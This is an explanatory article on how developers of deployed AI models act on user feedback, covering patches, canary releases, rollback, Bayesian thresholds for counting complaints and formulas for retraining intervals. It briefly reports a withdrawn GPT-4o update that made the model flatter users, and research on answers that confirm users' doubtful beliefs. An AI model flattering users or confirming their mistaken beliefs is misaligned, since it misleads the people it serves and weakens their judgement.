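# Turning user feedback into changes in deployed AI models: patches, batched retraining and staged rollout

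## How feedback reaches a deployed model, and what can be changed

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, for example in a chat application, a code editor or a company's help desk. Developers keep changing such models after release, partly in response to user feedback. Feedback includes anything users do that shows how well an answer served them, such as pressing a thumbs-down button, writing that the answer is wrong, asking again in different words, or leaving. The developer has to work out from this what went wrong, whether it matters to other users, and what to change.

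Language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can usually trace a software fault to a line of code and correct it, but no single line produces a given answer from a language model, and fixing one fault can cause another elsewhere. The model is also only one of several parts that shape what the user sees, and it is usually the slowest to change.

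### The parts behind an answer

The model itself consists of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Training sets the weights, and in most products they then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights that the developer can test, release or restore later.

The developer places a system prompt before the user's first message, with standing instructions in ordinary language on matters such as tone, length and what to refuse. One setting, reasoning effort, controls how long the model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally improves the answer but makes the user wait longer. Many products also search a collection of documents and paste the most relevant passages into the prompt, so an answer about refunds depends as much on the company's refunds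 page as on the model. Filters, some of them smaller models, check requests and answers and block a few. Serving code connects the user to the model's weights. It picks a server for each request, trims long conversations, and selects each word from the probabilities that the weights produce.

Any of these parts can cause a bad answer, and the user can't tell which one did. In August 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a faulty configuration on some of the company's servers caused the problem.

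A developer can change some parts much faster than others. The times below are rough and exclude the time it takes to find the cause.

| Part | Time to make a change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Restore the old text |
| Settings | Minutes to hours | Restore the old value |
| Retrieved documents | Minutes to hours for one page | Restore the old page |
| Filters | Hours for a word list or threshold; days or weeks for a trained filter | Switch the filter off or restore the old one |
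| Serving code | Days, longer across several hardware platforms | Put the old code back on every server |
| Weights | Hours in the fastest systems, weeks or months in most | Load an earlier checkpoint, and lose whatever else the new one improved |

OpenAI used both ends of this range in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, while returning to the earlier weights took around 24 hours.

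Finding the cause of a problem often takes longer than fixing it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates for several changes to its coding tool in 2026. Two of them could be undone in moments, but the company took days or weeks to learn that it needed to. It lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4 and restored it on April 7, after users complained. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, which it removed on April 20.

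How often a model's weights can be updated depends heavily on the product. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a feature in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. It reports that most developers release a new model only every few months, but that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next one. Cursor could do this so quickly partly because the feature handled over 400 million requests a day and programmers accept or ignore each suggestion within moments. A chatbot that gives advice about a lease doesn't get feedback that quickly.

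### What each kind of feedback shows

Ratings are the simplest kind of feedback. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it doesn't show what, and it may refer to a whole conversation instead of one answer. Few people rate answers at all. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* by recording the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid participants as they read answers. With these signals, a model predicted which answer a person preferred correctly 64% of the time, compared with 55% from the text alone. This is a real improvement, but few users would agree to let a webcam track their eyes.

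A more serious weakness is that ratings record how an answer felt at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sorted over 500,000 rated Claude interactions by whether the model might be weakening the user's judgement, for instance by confirming a doubtful belief or making a personal decision for them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where this might be happening. The pattern reversed where users had acted on the model's advice and showed signs of regret. The comparison doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, but it suggests that a high rating is weak evidence of a good answer.

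Written corrections carry much more information because they say or show what the answer should have been. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers and asked models to improve them. A small model repaired 78% of the errors when it was given simulated user feedback, and 43% when it was not. However, many comments from real users apply only to the person who wrote them. For example, someone may ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, but the next person who asks for pasta may want bacon. When the same team had a model sort real feedback, it classified 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

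People also give feedback without meaning to when they rephrase a request, point out a mistake, or ask for something that was missing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand. In their sample from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onward contained feedback. But this feedback can be ambiguous. A user may rephrase a question because the answer was poor, because the question was poor, or because they have changed their mind. It is also hard to detect automatically, and the language model that Liu and colleagues used found only about 36% of the feedback that human annotators had marked. Praise within conversations isn't always a sign of a good response, since some of it came from users who were pleased that a model had complied with a harmful request.

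Abandonment is the hardest signal to interpret, because the log looks the same whether a user left after one answer because they got what they needed or because they gave up. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who later regrets following a model's advice may never come back to say so.

Developers of coding tools can see what users do with the model's code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor tracked whether its coding model's edits stayed in the user's project and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up. A kept edit is better evidence than a rating because the programmer's own work now relies on it. Still, people keep code with errors they have not noticed, and delete good code when their plans change.

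### From feedback to new weights

Developers use two main methods to turn such feedback into new weights. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests paired with good answers and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce those answers. A user's correction fits this method well because the original request can be paired with the corrected answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Nobody has to supply the right answer. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning, combining reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

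Suppose the developer of Cursor wants its model to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing, though the reward in actual use was more complicated. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing below that point. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the same feedback would teach the model to show nothing below 50%, so the result depends on the developer's choice of rewards as well as the feedback.

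Both methods need many examples, because a single reaction is noisy and a change to the weights can affect answers on any subject. Developers therefore usually retrain in batches, collecting feedback over a period and training on it together to produce one new version.

### One complaint, from report to release

A developer who receives a complaint has to decide how many consistent reports are enough to act on, whether the fault needs an immediate patch, when to retrain on a batch, and how to release the result without breaking what already worked. A hypothetical example shows where each decision arises.

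A bookkeeper in Leeds uploads an invoice and asks an assistant when payment is due. The invoice says 03/04, which means 3 April in Britain, but the assistant answers March 4. The bookkeeper presses thumbs-down and writes, "This is 3 April." Reporting the conversation lets engineers read it, which privacy rules might otherwise prevent. Anthropic found that its own limits on engineers' access to conversations made faults harder to reproduce.

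One report proves little, so the developer looks for others like it. In the method that Sharma and colleagues used on 1.5 million conversations, a language model writes a short description of each relevant conversation, software groups descriptions with similar meanings, and a model then summarises each group without quoting anyone. The summaries are sometimes inaccurate, so somebody should check a few of the original conversations where the rules allow it. Suppose the group on misread dates reaches 60 reports in two weeks, nearly all from Britain, Ireland and Australia. American users have had no reason to complain, because the assistant reads their dates correctly. A developer who only counted complaints might switch every date to the British order and make the assistant misread dates for a larger group.

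Engineers then diagnose the fault by running the bookkeeper's request again, changing one part at a time. They remove lines from the system prompt, raise the reasoning effort, and check that the serving code passed on the whole invoice. If removing a line makes the fault disappear, that line is the likely cause. Here the fault persists through every change, so it probably lies in the model's weights.

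New weights are weeks away, and in the meantime people may pay bills on the wrong day. The engineers can write a patch, a quick, narrow change aimed at one fault and usually made outside the weights. They add an instruction to the system prompt telling the assistant to look for clues in the document when a date has two possible readings, and to ask if there are none. The case for patching after the first report would be much stronger if the assistant had misread the dates on a prescription. The engineers also put corrected examples, including American invoices, into the next training batch so that they can eventually delete the instruction. Leaving it in place is risky because instructions interact. The line that Anthropic removed in April 2026 did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt.

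Before any user sees the patched version, the engineers run a shadow test, in which the candidate answers copies of live requests while users still see the old version's answers. A replay test does the same with saved conversations. The candidate now reads the invoices correctly, but it has started to ask about dates in files where the format was clear. This is a regression, something that worked in the old version and fails in the new one, and each test case that goes from right to wrong is a negative flip. There can be thousands of paired answers, too many for people to read, so developers often have another model judge them, with mixed results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested a strong judge model on pairs of answers in which only one had repaired a planted error. It chose the repaired answer 81% of the time when a small model had written the pair, but only 55% when a larger model had.

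Once the instruction is reworded, the patch goes to a canary deployment, a release to a small share of users that stops if the new version does worse. Google's *Canarying Releases* shows that if a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, it adds just one percentage point to the overall failure rate. Spotify's *Canary release* puts the typical share of users at 1% or less, and limits the purpose to detecting obvious harm such as crashes and delays.

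A group that small may contain very few bookkeepers in Leeds. To learn whether the patch reduces misread dates, the developer needs an A/B test. This test randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and runs until the groups are large enough to reveal a modest difference. A version can pass a canary without improving anything, although Google treats canarying as a form of A/B testing and the two share machinery.

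If the results remain good, every user gets the new version. If not, the developer rolls back the update, returning all users to the earlier version. A rollback can take effect immediately for new requests, but it does not undo what the withdrawn version has already written to shared data. arc42's *Canary deployment* notes this limit for software in general. If the assistant had entered wrong due dates in the bookkeeper's ledger, they would remain after the rollback, and someone would have to find them.

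## Theory: how many consistent reports justify a change, and when one is enough

In the invoice example, the developer acted after 60 reports in two weeks. Whether six reports, or one, would have been enough depends on how much the developer would lose by acting on a false report and by ignoring a true one.

### A threshold from two costs

A developer who reads a group of similar complaints can make two mistakes. One is to change a model that had nothing wrong with it, which wastes work and may spoil answers that were fine. Call the cost of this C1. The other is to leave a real fault in place, at a cost of C2. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, changing the model costs (1 − *p*)C1 on average, and leaving it alone costs *p*C2. The change is worth making when *p*C2 is larger than (1 − *p*)C1, which rearranges to

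*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

This is a standard result for decisions in which some errors are worse than others, the subject of *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a needless change is nine times as bad as a missed fault, the threshold is 0.9. If a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a needless change, it is 0.01.

Bayes' rule links the threshold to the number of reports. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the fault is real divided by the probability that it isn't. Each new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely such a report is when the fault is real than when it isn't. Suppose only one complaint of this kind in 100 usually points to a real fault, so the odds start at 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies them by 4. The probability of a real fault is then about 4% after one report, 14% after two, 39% after three,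 72% after four and 91% after five.

A developer with a threshold of 0.9 therefore acts on the fifth report, while one with a threshold of 0.01 acts on the first. After that first report there is still a 96% chance that nothing is wrong, but acting has a lower expected loss than waiting. The starting probability of 1% already meets the lower threshold, so a developer who believed these numbers should have been testing for the fault before anyone complained.

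### How far the guesses move the answer

An obvious objection is that nobody knows these costs or probabilities. A developer can't put an exact price on a user's lost trust, and the starting odds for a new kind of fault are little better than a guess. But errors in them matter less than one might expect, because the number of reports needed grows only with the logarithm of the costs and the starting odds. If *L* is the likelihood ratio, the developer needs

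*n* > log(starting odds against the fault × C1/C2) / log *L*.

When *L* is 4, a tenfold error in the cost ratio or in the starting odds changes the number of reports needed by fewer than two. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Independent reports needed |
|---|---|
| None: odds of 1 to 99, threshold 0.9, *L* = 4 | 5 |
| Starting odds of 1 to 9 | 4 |
| Starting odds of 1 to 999 | 7 |
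| Threshold of 0.5 | 4 |
| Threshold of 0.99 | 7 |
| *L* = 10 | 3 |
| *L* = 2 | 10 |
| *L* = 1.5 | 17 |
| *L* = 1.1 | 72 |

The likelihood ratio matters most and is the easiest of the three to measure. A developer can review complaints that engineers have already investigated and compare how often each kind of report arrived when there was a fault and when there wasn't. A written correction with the invoice attached may have a ratio well above 4. People press thumbs-down for many reasons, so without a comment its ratio may be just above 1, and then it takes dozens of them to show anything.

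### Why raw counts mislead

The calculation so far leaves out how long the reports took to arrive. Suppose a real fault would produce two reports a week on average, and a healthy model would produce one every two weeks. Each report still multiplies the odds of a fault by 4, but time without reports lowers them. If reports arrive at random, five in one week give a probability of about 70%. Five spread over four weeks give about 2.5%, because a real fault would have produced eight on average by then.

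The reports may also not be independent. Fifty people who read the same viral thread and then complain have mostly repeated one observation. If every pair of reports has the same correlation *r*, then *n* reports carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* at 0.5, the 50 reports count as 1.96, and the probability of a real fault stays near 14%. More reports from the same thread hardly help, since the formula can never exceed 1/*r*, which is two here. With *r* at 0.1, nine reports are worth five independent ones. With *r* at 0.2, no number of reports quite reaches five.

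This *r* should cover only what the reports share apart from the fault itself, because fifty strangers who each run into the same bug will also agree, and their agreement is good evidence. The formula is approximate here because it describes the precision of an average and real reports are not all equally correlated. But the low ceiling is a general feature of dependent sources. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives upper limits for sources with correlated errors and calls them "remarkably low".

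A realistic value of *r* is hard to find. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations within groups between 0 and 0.20, but that range applies to studies that randomise whole groups, such as seminar classes. A thread that tells people what to complain about could easily produce a higher correlation. Counting each thread, company or shared template as one source is safest, and it also weakens a hostile campaign from many accounts.

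Asking several AI models to confirm a complaint has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. A unanimous panel is therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than nine independent confirmations.

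Counts also depend on who responds. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system that looked 34% satisfactory from its ratings, when the corrected figure was 83%. That gap would arise if dissatisfied users were between nine and ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. The paper proposes grouping conversations by topic, estimating quality within each group, and weighting the groups by their share of all traffic instead of their share of feedback. In simulations, this came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality, while the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43. The method worked only when the developer supplied rough figures for how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond; without them, its estimates were off by 22 to 33 points.

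Even a correct count of reports is a weak guide to how serious a fault is. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, studied a year of feedback on the Chinese app WeChat and five related services, over 50 million items. They read 10,000 by hand and found that 4,450 reported no fault; some of these were suggestions or questions. They then sorted 509 confirmed faults, which engineers had traced to user feedback, into five levels of severity. More severe faults generally drew more reports, but one at the second-highest level drew only 15, while one at the lowest drew 10,500. A developer who handled faults in order of report count would have reached the more serious one very late. Angry wording and long messages were also poor guides to severity.

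### Watching a thousand topics at once

A large developer may sort complaints into 1,000 topics and check each one daily for an unusual rise. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 topics with no real fault will produce an average of 50 false alarms a day, and engineers will soon stop reading them.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of topics. Each topic then has a 0.005% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm that day stays below 5%. If a topic usually gets 20 reports a day, arriving independently at a steady average rate, about 28 reports are enough to pass the uncorrected 5% test. The corrected threshold is 41, because a healthy topic reaches 40 reports on 0.0053% of days, which is slightly too often, and 41 on 0.0025%.

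This correction makes real faults harder to detect. If a fault doubles the topic's average to 40 reports a day, the count reaches the uncorrected threshold of 28 on 98% of days but the corrected threshold of 41 on only 46%. Bunched reports raise the threshold further. If the same 20 reports came from four threads of five people each, the corrected threshold would be 15 threads, or 75 reports. Checking every day also adds chances of a false alarm. Sequential tests, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2022), can control that risk.

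A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by setting one threshold for taking a closer look and a higher one for changing the model. Reading ten conversations takes an engineer perhaps half an hour, so C1 for a closer look is tiny, and fairly few reports can justify one.

### Published thresholds

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, because they too receive voluntary reports that are incomplete, duplicated and swayed by publicity. A common screening test compares a side effect's share of the reports on one drug with its share of the reports on other drugs. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies this test to Japanese reports on antibiotics for resistant infections. It flags a drug and side effect if there are at least three cases, the ratio of the two shares is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic is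 at least 4, which chance alone would produce less than one time in 20. It also corrects for the number of combinations tested. According to *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase*, the three-case minimum is meant to avoid relying on anecdotes and to keep the statistics stable.

Regulators use these numbers to decide what to investigate, but the numbers don't show that a drug caused anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the analyst choose the screening threshold. Under FDA's *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, one well-documented case can also be enough to raise a concern, particularly if the effect returned when the patient took the drug again or if it hardly ever occurs without the drug. A report that meets either condition has a very high likelihood ratio. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) wants objectively defined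 criteria where possible, but its guidance doesn't prescribe the details of a screening system because these depend on the database.

Car safety regulators don't use a fixed count either. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says there is "no established number" of reports needed before the agency investigates. Its staff weigh the number of complaints and the severity of the outcomes against how many of the vehicles are on the road and how long they have been there.

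Published figures for AI systems are scarcer. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa learned from rephrased requests only above a minimum number of customers and interactions, and it dropped rewrites that did worse in a significance test at the 0.01 level. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2020) describe the system in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* but don't give the minimum. Morandi and Viswanathan propose an alert when the Bayes factor for a change in a topic's quality reaches 10, meaning that the data multiply the odds of a change by 10. They advise developers to adjust the figure and have not tested it on live traffic. If the odds start at 1 to 99, a factor of 10 raises the probability to only 9%, which is enough to justify a closer look but usually not a change to the model.

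None of these sources supports a general number of reports that justifies changing an AI model. The figure of five reports in the worked example follows from that example's assumptions, which developers have to replace with their own.

### When a patch should not wait

The same rule applies when a developer expects to retrain soon and must choose between patching now and leaving the fault until the next batch. Let *H* be the harm that a patch would prevent before the next batch, roughly the harm per case times the cases per day times the days remaining. Let *K* be the total loss from patching, including the good answers the patch spoils. If the fault isn't real, patching wastes *K*. If it is real, waiting allows *H* but avoids *K*, for a net loss of *H* − *K*. Substituting *K* for C1 and *H* − *K* for C2 shows that the developer should patch now if *p* is greater than *K*/*H*.

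Suppose the assistant misreads 200 due dates a day, each mistake costs someone £5 on average, and the next batch is 30 days away. Waiting would cost £30,000. If the patch costs £6,000, the threshold is 0.2, and the third report in the worked example passes it. If the next batch were only three days away, waiting would cost £3,000, and the developer should leave the fault for the batch even if it is certainly real. Now suppose the assistant misreads one prescription a day, with an average harm of £20,000. Waiting 30 days would cost £600,000, so the threshold falls to 0.01. The first report is then enough, even though far fewer people are affected.

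Severity, spread and the time until the next batch all raise *H*. The developer should estimate spread from how many conversations could trigger the fault, because the number of complaints may be far too low. Whether users can notice the fault in time also matters. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) ranks potential defects in a grid from green through yellow to red. A defect that could kill or severely injure someone without warning is yellow even at the lowest of five frequency levels and red at the next. If the driver would probably notice the problem first, the same injury becomes yellow only at the third level. A minor injury becomes yellow only at the fifth. By that reasoning, a wrong but plausible dose is more urgent than a garbled answer, which nobody would follow.

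Reproducibility affects *p*. If engineers can run the request again and get the same wrong answer, they no longer have to rely on the number of reports. A check that always confirms real faults and wrongly confirms only one false report in 256 multiplies the odds as much as four more reports would, so one report plus that check is worth five reports. Failing to reproduce a fault is weaker evidence, because a language model may give different answers to the same request. If a fault appears in one run out of 20, ten runs will miss it 60% of the time, and engineers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reproducing the fault also lets them test whether the patch works.

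The last two considerations, narrowness and reversibility, lower *K*. An instruction that applies only to dates with two possible readings can spoil fewer answers than one that tells the assistant to question every document. A patch that engineers can withdraw in minutes does less damage if it is wrong, provided somebody is watching for errors. A quick patch is hardest to justify when the change is broad and hard to undo. In that case, the developer may do better to switch off the affected feature until it understands the fault.

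The developer can also wait a day for more evidence. After two reports of misread due dates, with *p* at 14%, waiting another day costs about £140 in expected harm and may bring a decisive report. After one report of a misread prescription, waiting a day costs nearly £800 and someone's health may be at risk, so the engineers should run the check that afternoon.

### Errors of fact and matters of taste

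One verified report can settle whether an answer was factually wrong. If an assistant gives the wrong deadline for a tax return and an engineer confirms the right one with the tax office, further complaints aren't needed to prove the error, though they may help show how often it occurs. It doesn't matter how many users were happy with the wrong date. The engineer still has to check where the correction applies, since 03/04 usually means 3 April in Leeds but March 4 in Chicago.

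Reports about taste need a different calculation, because a complaint can be sincere and the change still be a bad idea. Many users may find the assistant's answers too long, but the developer also needs to know how many others like the answers as they are. If each person who wants the change would gain *g* from it and each of the others would lose *l*, a new default is worthwhile only when the share of users who want it exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*), which is one half when *g* and *l* are equal.

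Complaints alone can't reveal that share. Suppose an assistant has a million users, 1,000 write to ask for shorter answers, and 100 ask for longer ones. If one dissatisfied user in 100 writes in, about 100,000 want shorter answers, 10,000 want longer ones, and the other 890,000 are content and have no reason to write. Shortening every answer could then please a tenth of the users and annoy most of the rest, even though requests for shorter answers outnumber requests for longer ones ten to one. To measure the share, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users or run an A/B test.

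It is often better to change the answers only for the person who asked. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's correction into a lasting rule for a coding agent, a model that writes and edits software. In a test using instructions written for the purpose, the system accepted 113 of the 120 instructions that should have become lasting rules. Real users will probably be less clear about whether they mean a remark to last. But a mistaken personal rule inconveniences only one person, who can correct it again, so C1 is very small and a single report is usually enough.

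## Theory: how long to collect feedback before retraining

Most faults don't justify a patch and have to wait for the next batch, so the developer must also decide how often to retrain. Until a new version is released, the outdated model keeps making the same mistakes. But training, testing and rolling out a version takes about the same effort however many faults it fixes, so retraining more often means more work.

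### The simplest case

Suppose new faults appear at a steady rate of *a* per day. The weights stay the same, but users bring new kinds of requests, laws and prices change, and people come across faults that were there from the start. Each fault costs *c* per day until a new version fixes it, and each release costs *K*. (*K* stood for the loss from a patch in the previous section; here it is the cost of a release.)

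If the developer releases a version every *T* days, about *aT* faults appear in each cycle and wait *T*/2 days on average, so together they cost *acT*²/2. Dividing by *T* and adding the cost of the release gives an average daily cost of

*K*/*T* + *acT*/2.

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

*T* = √(2*K*/(*ac*)).

Manufacturers have long used a formula of the same form, dating from 1913, to decide how much stock to order at a time.

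If a release costs $50,000, four faults appear each day, and each fault costs $25 a day, the best interval is about 32 days and the total cost is about $3,160 a day. If a release costs $5,000 instead, the best interval falls to 10 days and the total cost to $1,000 a day. The best interval is proportional to the square root of *K*, so a tenfold cut in *K* shortens it only about threefold.

The square root also limits the damage from bad estimates. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by 25%, and misjudging *K* by a factor of two raises it by only 6%. A developer who doesn't know *a* can add up what unfixed faults have cost since the last release and start the next one when the sum reaches *K*, because at the best interval the faults in a cycle cost exactly *K*. If faults begin to appear twice as fast, the sum reaches $50,000 after about 22 days instead of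 32.

Patches lengthen the best interval between retraining runs because they make waiting cheaper. If they reduce the average cost of an unfixed fault from $25 a day to $5, the best interval rises to about 71 days.

### Weighing staleness by what users ask

The formula treats *c* as known, but the harm from an outdated model depends on what people ask it. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an estate agency whose model predicts house prices. If the price of studio flats changes but customers only ask about mansions, retraining helps the agency very little.

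Their method receives two streams in batches: questions from users, and examples with known answers. For a question *q*, it estimates the model's staleness as

(1/*n*) Σ sim(*q*, *x*) × loss(*x*),

where the sum runs over the *n* latest examples. The loss is 1 if the model gets example *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The similarity is 1 when the question and the example are identical and close to 0 when they have little in common, so an error counts only if users are asking about something like it. The method adds up these values for all the questions in the batch, then subtracts the same sum calculated on the examples that the model was trained on. Without this subtraction, a run of questions that had always been hard would look like a reason to retrain, although a new model would do no better on them.

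The operator sets the cost of retraining, κ, in the same units. If training takes five seconds and κ is 150, the operator would accept 30 more wrong answers to save one second of training. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested three rules, which retrain when staleness in the current batch passes a threshold, when accumulated staleness passes a threshold (much like the running total above), or at a fixed interval. They chose each threshold or interval to minimise total cost on the first 25 of 100 batches, then tested it on the other 75.

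They compared these rules with two drift alarms, which trigger retraining when a model's errors change. ADWIN compares errors in an older and a newer window, and DDM checks whether the error rate has risen well above its lowest level. The table shows how far each policy's total cost exceeded that of the best possible schedule in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

| Task | Staleness threshold | Fixed interval, chosen by cost | ADWIN alarm | DDM alarm | Never retrain |
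|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 286% | 157% | 17% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 86% | 100% | 141% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 38% | 74% | 57% | 189% |

The alarms had high costs mainly because they retrained so often. On electricity prices, ADWIN retrained 20 times on average and the staleness threshold 2.4 times. The extra retraining did improve accuracy, with ADWIN reaching 72% against the threshold's 68% on electricity prices, and 80% against 66% on forest cover. An operator who can retrain cheaply might therefore prefer the alarm. The comparison also favours the staleness rules because it measures cost with the same staleness estimate they were tuned to minimise, not with users' actual losses.

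### Forecasting the next model

A staleness score describes the current model, but the decision also depends on how good its replacement would be and how long the improvement would last. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast both. They define the total cost of a schedule as

α × (number of retrains) + (sum of the error rates in each period),

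where α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, a wrong answer costs $2, and a release costs $50,000. Then α is 0.25, and a release pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by five percentage points for five months.

The forecaster is a simple linear regression. It starts from 21 error rates, obtained by testing models from seven past periods on later data, and predicts the error rate of any model, including one not yet trained, in any future period. Its inputs are when the model was trained, when it will be used, the gap between the two, and how much the data have recently shifted. Because forecasts based on so few observations are unreliable, the method uses a range of possible costs. It retrains only if the 95th percentile of the total cost is lower with retraining than without.

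Regol and colleagues tested this on seven datasets over eight periods each, and it had the lowest cost on six of the datasets. On electricity prices its cost was 6% above the best possible schedule, compared with 12% for the staleness threshold and 16% for ADWIN. On photographs of wild animals, the figures were 22%, 58% and 50%. On flight delays the staleness threshold did slightly better, and on a dataset of online reviews the two were almost equal. These percentages are smaller than those in the table partly because the total cost here includes errors that no schedule could have avoided.

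The forecaster's advantage was larger when it had little history. On one synthetic dataset, the forecaster and the staleness threshold had nearly equal costs with seven past periods, but with only two, the threshold's cost was 2.65 times the forecaster's. This matters for a developer who has released only a few versions. The forecaster still retrained too rarely when the cost of retraining was low. On electricity prices with α at 0.1, it retrained 2.5 times on average, compared with 5.6 for the best schedule.

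Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If *L* is the largest difference in error rate that one period's newer training data can make, the best schedule over *T* periods has at most *T* − √(α/*L*) retrains. Over eight periods, retraining therefore can't be worthwhile if α is more than 49 times *L*. The limit is loose, since on a synthetic dataset it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, while the best schedule already included no retraining once α reached about 0.5.

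### Fixed schedules, alarms and cost-based rules

The two papers' results differ on simple schedules. The fixed interval beat both alarms on all three tasks in the table, but ADWIN, at its stricter setting, beat the fixed interval on six of Regol and colleagues' seven datasets. One likely reason is that the alarm went off 20 times in the first paper's electricity test but only about once in the second's. Nobody had set the alarm's sensitivity with the cost of retraining in mind, so whether it retrained too often was partly luck.

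A larger comparison shows other ways alarms fail. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations in which each policy was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrains. On synthetic data with a sudden change, a fixed schedule reached 70% accuracy afterwards, while two alarms, ADWIN and a simple error threshold, reached 61% and 62%. With a gradual change, the schedule reached 71%, the error threshold 61% and ADWIN 55%. The error threshold had usually used most of its retrains in response to random noise before anything changed, and ADWIN often missed slow changes. The alarms did slightly better than the schedule when conditions kept switching back and forth, though chance could explain that difference.

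A fixed schedule does badly if its interval is set without regard to the cost of retraining. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, ranked six policies on 13 data streams. When a retrain counted as much as one wrong prediction, retraining about every 2,700 examples had the best average rank, 1.8. When a retrain counted as much as 200 wrong predictions, the same schedule had an average rank of 4.0, fifth out of six, although the differences between policies were then no larger than chance could produce. The schedule used the same interval in both cases, but by the square-root formula, a 200-fold rise in retraining cost should make the interval about 14 times as long.

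A weakness of cost-based rules is that they depend on an estimate of the benefit. Sadeghian and colleagues also tested a rule that retrained after an alarm only if the expected gain covered the cost. When a retrain cost as much as 1,000 errors, the rule almost stopped retraining on forest cover, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. A policy that ignored cost did better there, even counting the cost of its extra retrains. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) reports that a learned rule updated a flight-delay model about a sixth as often as a fixed schedule and scored higher on one measure of accuracy. But every policy that updated the model had a balanced accuracy of 50% or 51%, and guessing gives 50%, so the result is weak evidence for any of them.

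Most developers can sensibly start with a fixed retraining interval calculated from rough costs. An alarm can then prompt a closer look instead of a retrain. A forecaster is worth trying once there are several past versions to learn from. The cost estimate can be rough, since on the one dataset where Regol and colleagues checked, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far from its true value.

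### What changes with language models

All these experiments used small classifiers, and the right answers eventually became available. Users of a language model rarely supply the right answer, and a new version of the model can behave differently on any subject. The square-root formula therefore needs several adjustments for language models.

The formula assumes that releases only remove faults, but they can also cause regressions. If each release has a probability *q* of a serious regression that costs *R*, the developer should replace *K* with *K* + *qR*. With a 20% chance of a $150,000 regression, the expected cost of the $50,000 release rises to $80,000, and the best interval rises from 32 days to 40. The effect is much greater for cheaper releases. The same risk raises the expected cost of the $5,000 release to $35,000, and its best interval from 10 days to 26. A developer who automates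 training without also reducing regressions therefore gets only part of the benefit.

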